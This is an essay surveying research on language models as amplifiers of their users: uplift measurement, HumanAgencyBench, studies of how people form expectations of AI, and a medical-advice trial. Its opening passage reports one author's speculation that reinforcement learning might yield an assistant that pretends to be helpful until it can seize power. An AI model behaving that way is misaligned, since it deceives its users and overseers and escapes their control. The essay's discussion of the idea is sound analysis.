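In the last case, an assistant does everything for free, and the user only writes the request. The post describes today's chatbots as this case, and as the strangest of the four. The model has to predict what a helpful, harmless and honest assistant would do, but no such assistant existed for it to learn from. The description doesn't specify how the assistant would behave if someone provoked it, or whether its values would stay close to the user's.

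The author thinks the simpler predictions are safer because they have a right answer in the real world. A perfect autocomplete would type something harmful only if its user was about to. But many characters would fit the role of the assistant, including one that pretends to be helpful until it has a chance to take power. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, could make this worse by favouring whichever character earns the most reward. The author suspects that such training would produce a scheming assistant more easily than a scheming imitation of the user, since users don't scheme against themselves. The author calls this "a wild guess", and the post reports no experiment that tests it.

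The safest version of an amplifier is also the least useful, because people often want help with things they could not do in an afternoon, such as translating a letter into Japanese or making sense of a blood test. To predict how someone who knows no Japanese would translate the letter given more time, the system has to assume years of study. The proposal concedes that predictions this far from the user's actual situation lose their meaning, and gives the example of a user who spends a year perfecting one email to a manager. Two testers could disagree about what that email would say, and no observation could show who was right.

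Even a simple, well-defined prediction protects only against a system that departs from its user's intentions. If the user is planning a fraud, an accurate amplifier will help with it. A company that sells to the general public would still have to decide what its system should refuse to do.

### Bicycles, levers and co-workers

The idea of amplifying people is much older than language models. In a 1962 report on "augmenting human intellect", the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person and their tools, language and methods as a single system to improve. Apple co-founder Steve Jobs later called the computer a "bicycle for the mind". A cyclist still pedals and steers but gets much further than a walker for the same effort.

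Company leaders have taken up this language for AI. *Embrace AI as 'Cognitive Amplifier' Urges Microsoft CEO* (eWEEK, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft used the phrase in a blog post about the year ahead. According to The Decoder, Nadella wanted to develop Jobs's metaphor by treating AI as scaffolding for human potential, and asked how people will relate to one another once everyone has such an amplifier.

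Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that artificial general intelligence would be "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness". In June 2025 he wrote that existing systems could already "significantly amplify the output of people using them". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) expects AI to give people more "capability and agency". *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) promises systems that help people "do more of what they choose" without replacing their judgement about what matters. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) gives human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far its abilities exceed people's.

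The same leaders also describe AI as a worker. *Three Observations* asks readers to imagine a million "virtual co-workers" who write software. Altman and Pachocki list an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals. Nadella's blog post *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* warns that companies are letting AI systems take "mission-critical actions on our behalf". A company can reasonably sell both kinds of product, but showing that a model substitutes well for a person does not show that it makes people more capable.

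OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) comes closest to addressing this gap. It uses the term "capability overhang" for the difference between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. As evidence, it reports that a typical power user uses seven times as much computation as a typical user, and says that power users can therefore produce more valuable work. But computation is an input to the work, so the figure does not show how much ChatGPT adds. People who use more computation may have got more done to begin with, or may have harder problems.

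### What each framing makes a tester measure

Under the assistant framing, a tester gives the system a task and asks whether the result meets a standard. Under the amplifier framing, the tester needs a person, and the basic measure is uplift:

uplift = what people achieve with the system − what they achieve without it

An amplifier should also produce what its user wanted, and uplift alone doesn't measure that. Someone who accepts whatever a model writes may finish ten times as many letters, but few of them may contain what the person would have said.

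The two kinds of test can give different results for a blog post. Suppose a writer who would need three hours to write the post alone gives a model an outline and gets back a draft. An independent grader finds that the draft covers every point, contains no errors and reads well, so the model passes when tested as an assistant. But the draft sounds nothing like the writer, who reads it for 20 minutes, gives up and starts again, so the uplift is minus 20 minutes. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* describes much the same experience with drafts that AI had made from bullet points.

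A model can also fail a test and still save the writer time. Another model's draft has the right voice but leaves out one point and gets a date wrong, so it fails a test that requires full marks. If the writer needs an hour to repair the draft, that model has saved two hours.

A tester could directly measure the accuracy of the simplest of the four predictions. People would do a task alone and hand in their work before the system predicted it from the same starting material. Judges would then compare the prediction with the work. They would also need a second attempt by the same person, because a person's attempts at the same task differ, and the system can't be expected to match the first attempt more closely than the second one does. This experiment can't be run when the prediction concerns a year of work or a hired film crew.

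High accuracy and high uplift can also conflict. If a bookkeeper regularly makes a certain mistake, a system that predicts the bookkeeper's work perfectly will make the same mistake. The system saves time but doesn't improve the accounts. The bookkeeper presumably wants correct accounts, so a tester has to decide whether to compare the system's output with what users would have done or with what they were trying to do.

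Measuring uplift also makes it harder to test a model across many tasks, because uplift depends on the user as well as the task. A model might raise the share of leases that are acceptable from 90% to 92% for a lawyer and from 30% to 70% for a first-time landlord, so no single uplift figure for drafting leases would describe both. Advertisements that promise higher productivity are claims about uplift, so evaluating them requires knowing whose productivity the company measured.

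The number of participants needed is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% with a conventional statistical test, a tester needs nearly 400 people using the system and as many working without it for each task. Few evaluators can afford that for more than a handful of tasks. Testing the system alone is much cheaper, and would be enough if the results reliably predicted how well people do with it. One trial on medical advice checked this by testing models alone and with members of the public.

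### HumanAgencyBench

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, looked for a less resource-intensive way to test whether a model supports its user's agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment. Their benchmark scores models on six kinds of behaviour. The last column gives the average score for 20 models.

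| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves crucial information out of a request | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, than about money | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph containing one false statement | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
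| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote all the user requests. For each behaviour, it produced 3,000 candidates from instructions, a few handwritten examples and a randomly chosen sentence of background, such as that the user is choosing between two job offers. GPT-4.1 then rated the candidates, and Sturgeon and colleagues kept the 2,000 with the highest ratings. A program sorted these into 500 groups by similarity and took the most central request from each. The sampling frame therefore consists of requests simulated by one model, and a topic that few real users would raise can count as much as a common one.

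Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the answers. It started each answer at ten points and subtracted points for each fault on a list. In one item, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit called adjusted R-squared keeps falling as they add variables, and wants help working it out without a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer included guiding questions and a suggested experiment, and scored ten. Claude 3 Haiku's answer explained the reason directly. It lost seven points for giving the solution, five for a method that required no thinking from the student, four for including no guiding questions and two for suggesting no further learning. These deductions total 18, so it scored zero. A grader who checked only whether the statistics were right might have given Haiku's answer full marks.

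Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the worst on value manipulation, where they scored 23.3% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 60.7% and OpenAI's 21.2%. OpenAI's own models differed just as much on these decisions, with o3 scoring 48.8% and GPT-4.1 scoring 3.5%. Only the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently asked clarifying questions, scoring 66.9%, while 12 of the 20 models scored below 10%. Almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

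The low averages partly reflect strict grading. On important decisions, the models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action, which many people would find reasonable. Sturgeon and colleagues read samples of the answers on value manipulation and found that the models generally accepted the user's strange priorities, even though the average score was 41.6%.

To check the grader, they had 468 people assess 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. So o3 was closer to the average rating than most people were, but people didn't agree much about which answers support a user's agency. Agreement between o3 and people was highest on important decisions, at 0.72, and lowest on encouraging learning, at 0.29.

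An ideal amplifier would do badly on parts of HumanAgencyBench. If a user believes something false and would never have checked it, a system that predicts the user's own work would repeat the error, but the benchmark gives points for correcting it. If a stressed user asks an amplifier to choose between two jobs, it would predict which one the user would take after long thought, and it would lose points for deciding. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts, noting, for example, that an experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question.

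The benchmark also doesn't measure uplift, because no real user uses the answers. A model could get full marks for encouraging learning and still leave students no better at statistics. The benchmark tests how an assistant treats its user's agency, and trials with people are needed to find out whether that treatment helps.

### Hundreds of choices that the user never sees

The amplifier framing fits autocomplete better than it fits agents, because an autocomplete user sees each suggestion and can reject it. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, asked a recent Anthropic model for a map, it made hundreds of small judgement calls without showing them to him. *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* quotes Mollick as saying "I no longer steer; I commission" and comparing the user to a patron who pays for a work and judges the result.

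This is a serious objection to calling such systems amplifiers, but less of a problem for measuring uplift. A person who commissions a map in ten minutes instead of drawing one in a week has gained a great deal, and people who delegate to architects still get houses they like. But delegation makes it difficult to find out whether the result is what the user wanted, because users can't object to choices they don't know about. A tester could have the agent log its choices and ask the user which ones they would have made differently. Even if the user would change only six of 300 choices (2%), one of the six might be important, such as which disputed border to draw.

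Asking users afterwards whether they are satisfied can also mislead testers, because the model may have influenced what the users wanted. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that working with a language model can produce what they call "midtended" agency, in which the system helps form the user's intentions as well as carry them out. Someone who began with a vague wish for a map may be delighted with the one they get partly because the model's output shaped that wish. To separate satisfaction from influence, testers should have users write down their aims before they see any output, though this works only for users who start with definite aims.

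### Whether a model can mean what it writes

Barandiaran and Almendros do not think language models are autonomous agents, since the models neither produce themselves nor set their own goals. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at language. They argue that strong claims about language models depend on two false assumptions: that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that text data contains everything essential about it. In their view, which comes from the enactivist school of cognitive science, language is something people do together, and it involves bodies, active participation and something at stake. A model has no body and nothing at stake, whereas a candidate in a job interview has to manage tone, posture and the relationship with the interviewer, and may not get the job if they get these wrong.

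They compare talking to a model with playing a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks. The world seems endless, but when the player approaches an object, its surface blurs because the game has no more detail to show. Similarly, they say, a model asked for specifics invents plausible ones. They conclude that a model can't be used to understand the real world, and is no more a collaborator than a sculptor's clay is.

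The practical part of this argument is much less convincing now. Its example of a model losing track of a conversation is from April 2023, and agents can now search files, run programs and correct their work when a program fails. Epoch AI relies on a model for some of its charts, which would make no sense if the model's output weren't reliably related to the data. The philosophical part doesn't depend on such failures, because a model could make perfect charts and still have nothing at stake in them.

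If Birhane and McGann are right, their argument weakens the assistant framing more than the amplifier framing, which does not require the model to be anyone. They write that a model's usefulness depends on its user's creativity and knowledge of its quirks, which is a good reason to test model and user together. But their account also casts doubt on whether a system can read a user's will from text. When two people misunderstand each other, they ask questions and refer to experiences they share. Birhane and McGann say that language models lack this kind of repair. That claim is supported for most models at the time by HumanAgencyBench, where the average for asking clarifying questions was 12.8%. One model did ask in a large majority of cases, which suggests that training was at least part of the reason the others did not.

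### A technology like print or markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses countless facts about supply and demand into one number. A language model similarly compresses an enormous body of human writing, losing some detail, and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues reject the view that a model is an intelligent agent, but they don't describe it as an extension of one person either.

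Farrell and colleagues say that making models larger will not turn them into agents, and that models simply sample and generate text and images. That is harder to maintain for systems that now carry out long jobs and check their own results. But the comparison with print and markets doesn't depend on this claim, because a system can both act on a user's behalf and be a way of reusing other people's knowledge.

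Treating language models as amplifiers draws attention to effects that a test of individual users can miss. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, and a model helps 50 of them write better letters. Each of those 50 might have a 1.5% chance of getting the job, compared with 0.5% for each of the others, and a trial would correctly measure an uplift of one percentage point. If all 100 use the model and benefit equally, each has a 1% chance, the same as if nobody had used it. The employer may gain from clearer letters, or may find it harder to tell the applicants apart.

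Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare ones, which could make culture more uniform. A tester can't detect this uniformity by grading letters one at a time, because each may be excellent. A tester could instead collect letters from many applicants who used the same model and measure whether those letters are more alike than letters people wrote alone.

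## How people form expectations of what a model can do

A model can help users only with the tasks they decide to give it. Most people try a few requests, or read what the company says about the product, and then guess how well the model will do everything else. Few run a benchmark before deciding.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe how people generalize from a model's answers as a "human generalization function". The function takes a question the model has answered and whether the answer was right, and returns a person's revised estimate of the chance that the model will get another question right. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may become more confident in its elementary arithmetic, but not change their estimate of its knowledge of Japanese literature.

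Researchers used an online survey to measure how seeing a model's performance on one question changes what people expect of it on another. Paid participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had done on a different question and could change their estimate. The survey didn't name the models. It produced 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from a difficult subset of BIG-bench.

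For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs likely to change expectations, and asked more about those. By BERT's estimates, a wrong answer changes expectations more often (46% of the time) than a right one (32%).

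In a test on 492 new pairs, BERT was given one pair that changed people's expectations and one that didn't, and it identified the one that did 81% of the time. A predictor that used only whether the first answer was right succeeded 60% of the time, and GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, succeeded 64% of the time. People's guesses therefore follow a pattern that a program can partly learn from the wording of the questions. But the 81% figure probably overstates BERT's accuracy, because the test pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of an earlier ranking by BERT itself, and typical pairs would be harder to predict.

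### When the stronger model does worse

On a benchmark, every model gets the same questions, so a model that can answer everything its rival can, and more, never scores lower. In ordinary use it can, because people choose the questions:

success in use = h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + … + hₙtₙ

Here t is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is that question's share of the user's requests. These shares work like task weights, except that they depend on what the user expects of the particular model.

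Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind and first tries both models on a multivariable problem. The weaker model fails, so the user gives it only the arithmetic questions. The stronger model succeeds, so the user gives it all three kinds, because a person who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus.

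| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Success rate in use | 100% | 67% |
| Net value if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs 0.5 | 100 | 150 |
| Net value if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs 5 | 100 | −300 |

The stronger model is the better choice unless a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. A user who knew about the gap would give the stronger model 200 questions, get 200 right answers, and do better than with the weaker model no matter how harmful mistakes are. The loss comes from the user's reasonable but wrong guess about single-variable calculus.

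Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any two models of this kind. Their proof uses a hypothetical case in which people ask the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only one it can answer, so it doesn't show that reversals are common.

### GPT-4 and the cost of a mistake

To test whether real models perform as people expect, researchers used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight models after seeing one answer from each. They compared these estimates with the models' actual answers on 500 sampled pairs of questions. A model scores well if people would correctly predict where it succeeds and where it fails. Failures get more weight when the user demands a higher chance of success. They count the same as successes for a user who demands a 50% chance, and 99 times as much for one who demands 99%.

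| Chance of success that the user demands | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at 50% and lowest at 99%.

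The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The scores have no margins of error, and at the 99% setting they span only 0.013. A score at that setting depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 and Alpaca a similar chance of correctly answering the questions each went on to fail, a little over 60% on average and slightly higher for GPT-4. The score also adjusts for how many questions a model fails, so failing fewer doesn't raise GPT-4's score. No participant actually chose questions for a model. The results do suggest that greater ability doesn't by itself make a model's failures easier to foresee.

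These results are out of date, since the eight models date from 2024 or earlier. In one of the failures, Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a short sum wrong. Newer models do far better on such questions, but their performance on longer work is still uneven, as GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench results showed. Expectations may also have changed now that so many people use chatbots, but only new surveys could show whether people can tell which tasks a model does reliably.

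### What is hard for people

People misjudge what AI can do partly because they judge it as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI* with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) solved 82% of them, and people solved 67%. ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how many people failed it, but participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about 3 points and their estimate of another person's chances by 6.5 points.

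*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't. This can lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux set up a choice in which both would be mistakes. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. If people took the easy problems and the AI took the hard ones, they would solve 72% on average, compared with 66% if the AI took them all.

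In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 practice choices, saw the result of each, and then settled on a policy for which tasks to give to an AI. For 59 of them, the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described as doing things. The other 58 saw a neutral "black box". In the human-like version, 34% gave every task to the AI and 55% found the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box version. Presentation therefore changed which tasks people delegated, although it is unclear from the experiment whether the name, the typing or the wording mattered most. Dreyfuss and Raux chose problems whose difficulty for humans didn't help predict the AI's performance. Judging a model like a person would help if the model did worse on problems that people find harder.

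Researchers found a similar effect outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a strange one. Among parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very helpful, so the strange mistakes discouraged some parents from trying a good product.

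*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people often underestimate AI most where working with it would help them most. Such errors are hard to correct through experience because people who never try a model on a task never see it succeed.

### One chatbot with three motives

People also form expectations from descriptions of a model, before they see any of its answers. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot either had no motives, cared about its users, or meant to manipulate them. Each person then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour. Roughly half used one based on GPT-3, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

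| Average rating out of 7 | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3 gives effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA gives effective mental health advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

Trust ratings for GPT-3 differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between participants told it was caring and those told it was manipulative, and ratings of its advice differed by about 0.5. The descriptions made no detectable difference to ratings of ELIZA, which participants found extremely repetitive. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative.

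Grouping people by the motive they ended up seeing in the chatbot makes the differences look much larger. Trust in GPT-3 was then 5.17 among people who saw it as "caring" and 2.38 among those who saw it as "manipulative". But this comparison is no longer randomized, because a bad conversation may have convinced some people that the chatbot was manipulative. The ratings also don't show whether anyone received better advice.

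In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) also measured the quality of the work. Each of 162 people used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A web page first described the model either accurately or as a better or worse model than it was. Participants then used it to generate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

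Before starting the tasks, people given a description that oversold the model rated it higher than people given one that undersold it, by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease of use and by 0.66 for intelligence. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The description also changed how people worked on the acronym task. Those given the overselling description sent more and shorter messages, and submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording.

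The quality of people's results depended on which model they had actually used, and the model's description had no reliable effect. A modest effect is still possible, because the estimate was imprecise and the GPT-5 grader agreed only loosely with human raters. Morabito and colleagues warn that users' ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, partly measure expectations. This warning applies more to satisfaction surveys than to Chatbot Arena's blind votes, although some voters may recognise a model's style.

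### Placebo AI

In placebo experiments, researchers tell participants that an AI is present when there is none. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found that this raised participants' expectations but didn't reduce their errors in word puzzles.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) also tried to lower expectations. Their 64 participants had to recognise letters flashed briefly on a screen. Half were told that an AI would adjust the pace of the task and improve their performance, and the other half that it would make them perform worse and feel more stressed. Everyone did the task once with the supposed AI on and once with it off.

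On average, people estimated 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. The negative description had no clear effect on these estimates. When participants thought the AI was on, they responded slightly faster (604 milliseconds instead of 611, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations) and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%.

Kloft and colleagues conclude that people still have high expectations of AI after reading a negative description of it, but some of this optimism may come from people who didn't take in the description. In their follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, and about half had to prove that they had understood it. Those people expected only about 3 more correct answers with the AI, which was indistinguishable from no gain, while the others expected about 20 more. Those who had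 understood the description still expected to do slightly better overall with the AI.

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them in two of three rounds that AI was assisting it. Expected performance rose from 3.61 to about 5.6 out of 7, or roughly one standard deviation. The students' speed and accuracy in clicking on targets didn't reliably change, nor did their ratings of workload or usability. In interviews, though, some described the "AI" mouse as smoother and faster. A sample of 28 could easily miss a small effect, but a customer who paid extra for this mouse would have gained little or nothing.

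A product can also suggest wide ability by displaying more features. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an assistant in a study of 270 Reddit users. One only summarised a post, while the other also tagged its topics and checked its facts. People noticed the extra functions, but these didn't reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent or trustworthy. Advertising a system for many tasks may therefore convince people that it does many things without convincing them that it does each one well.

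### No test yet of the amplifier framing

A description can change what people expect of a system and how they rate it, and the way the system is presented can change which tasks they delegate to it. But none of these experiments described the same model to one group as an amplifier of its user and to another as an assistant, so any claim about how the amplifier framing affects expectations is inferred from tests of other descriptions.

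The black-box experiment comes closest, and suggests that people may judge a system's strengths more accurately when it seems less like a person. But someone who hears that a model extends their abilities might expect it to be best at what they already do well, which could be just as misleading. *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that people who think of AI as a "friend" or "assistant" trust it more. This is a correlation, and people who already trust AI may choose warmer words for it.

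For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many said that AI had made them more capable, and serious mistakes seldom led them to use it less. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised an investor presentation and still hadn't delivered it ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it. The study included only daily users, so it would have missed people who gave up after such a failure. It also didn't measure whether the gains people felt were real.

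Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost by describing one model in both ways, asking people to predict its success on a range of tasks, and comparing the predictions with its actual results. With about 85 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, the size Morabito and colleagues found for usefulness and ease of use.

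## The medical advice trial, with the model alone and with a person

Medical advice is a useful test of uplift because people already ask chatbots for it, and doctors can agree on what a good answer is. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

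*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how much a model helps with that decision. The trial involved 1,298 adults in the UK and compared people who used a model with people who didn't, and with the models alone. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

### Ten imaginary patients

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The scenario also includes irrelevant details, such as what the student is studying, so participants had to work out what mattered. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

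Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from Cohere that searches the web) or no model. Those in the control group, who had no model, could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

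The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, which implies that just under half of the control group named one. The model therefore produced a negative uplift of about 13 percentage points on this measure. The groups did not differ reliably on the course of action, so uplift there was close to zero. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

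The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Longer lists therefore had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Comparing choices of a course of action is fairer, because people and models both had to pick one of five options. The gap there was about 12 points, and the models' own results were not impressive.

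### Where the answer was lost

In conversations with participants, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%, or about 69% on average. So about 26 of the missing percentage points were lost because the models didn't mention a relevant condition, and at least 34 more were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards their own guess.

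The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One conversation included both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In the most extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

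Many participants left the correct condition out of their answers even when it came up in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but others were more careful. One appears to have held back some facts to check the model's suggestions against them, and a few steered the conversation away from a model's mistake.

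### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

In a medical exam question, the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in clinical language. The model doesn't need to find out what the patient forgot to mention, and nobody has to decide whether to believe its answer. An exam leaves out both steps where the trial's participants went wrong.

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, choosing questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. Noise may explain some of this, since only ten questions concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage and six concerned tinnitus. It is a less likely explanation for the several cases in which a model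 scored over 80% on the exam questions and fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

Simulated patients come closer to real use because they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models. These patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for human participants. They also behaved far more uniformly than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success in naming conditions had no detectable relationship to people's success on the same scenario.

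A model playing a patient can leave out medical terms, but it is probably still good at identifying which symptoms matter. Real people differ in what they notice, how much they type and whom they believe. A tester would have to build those differences into the simulation, using data from real users to get them right.

The trial was a kind of simulation, since the participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened. The researchers also assigned the tasks, whereas people normally choose what to ask a model by guessing what it can do. The trial left out those guesses, which Vafa and colleagues call the human generalization function.

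### Newer models and redesigned chatbots

The participants used the models between August and October 2024, and much stronger models had replaced them by the time the paper came out. But more medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already did this successfully 94.9% of the time when given the full text. Most of the improvement would have to come from how a model asks questions and explains its answers.

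No published trial seems to have repeated the design with the leading models of 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered a similar trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search among 6,360 people. It finished in July 2025, but the results do not appear to have been published yet.

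A smaller randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, compared ChatGPT with Ada, an app that asks users a structured series of questions about their symptoms. People decided how urgently a case needed care, then used one of the two and decided again. Ada's users improved from 53.2% correct to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's users went from 54.8% to 54.2%. The main difference was in cases that needed only self-care. The share of these that users recognised rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT.

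Doctors ask questions in this way when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors could reach the finally accepted diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone for 66 of 80 new patients. Ordinary chatbots have tended to rely on users to say what matters, and HumanAgencyBench found that most models from 2024 and 2025 seldom asked clarifying questions.

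*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gets better results by leading the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, and the other four interviewed the user. A chatbot was scored as correct if its top five diagnoses included one that the user later reported receiving from a doctor. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. It made little difference whether they followed a doctor's standard questions (77.5% accurate) or chose their own (72.1%).

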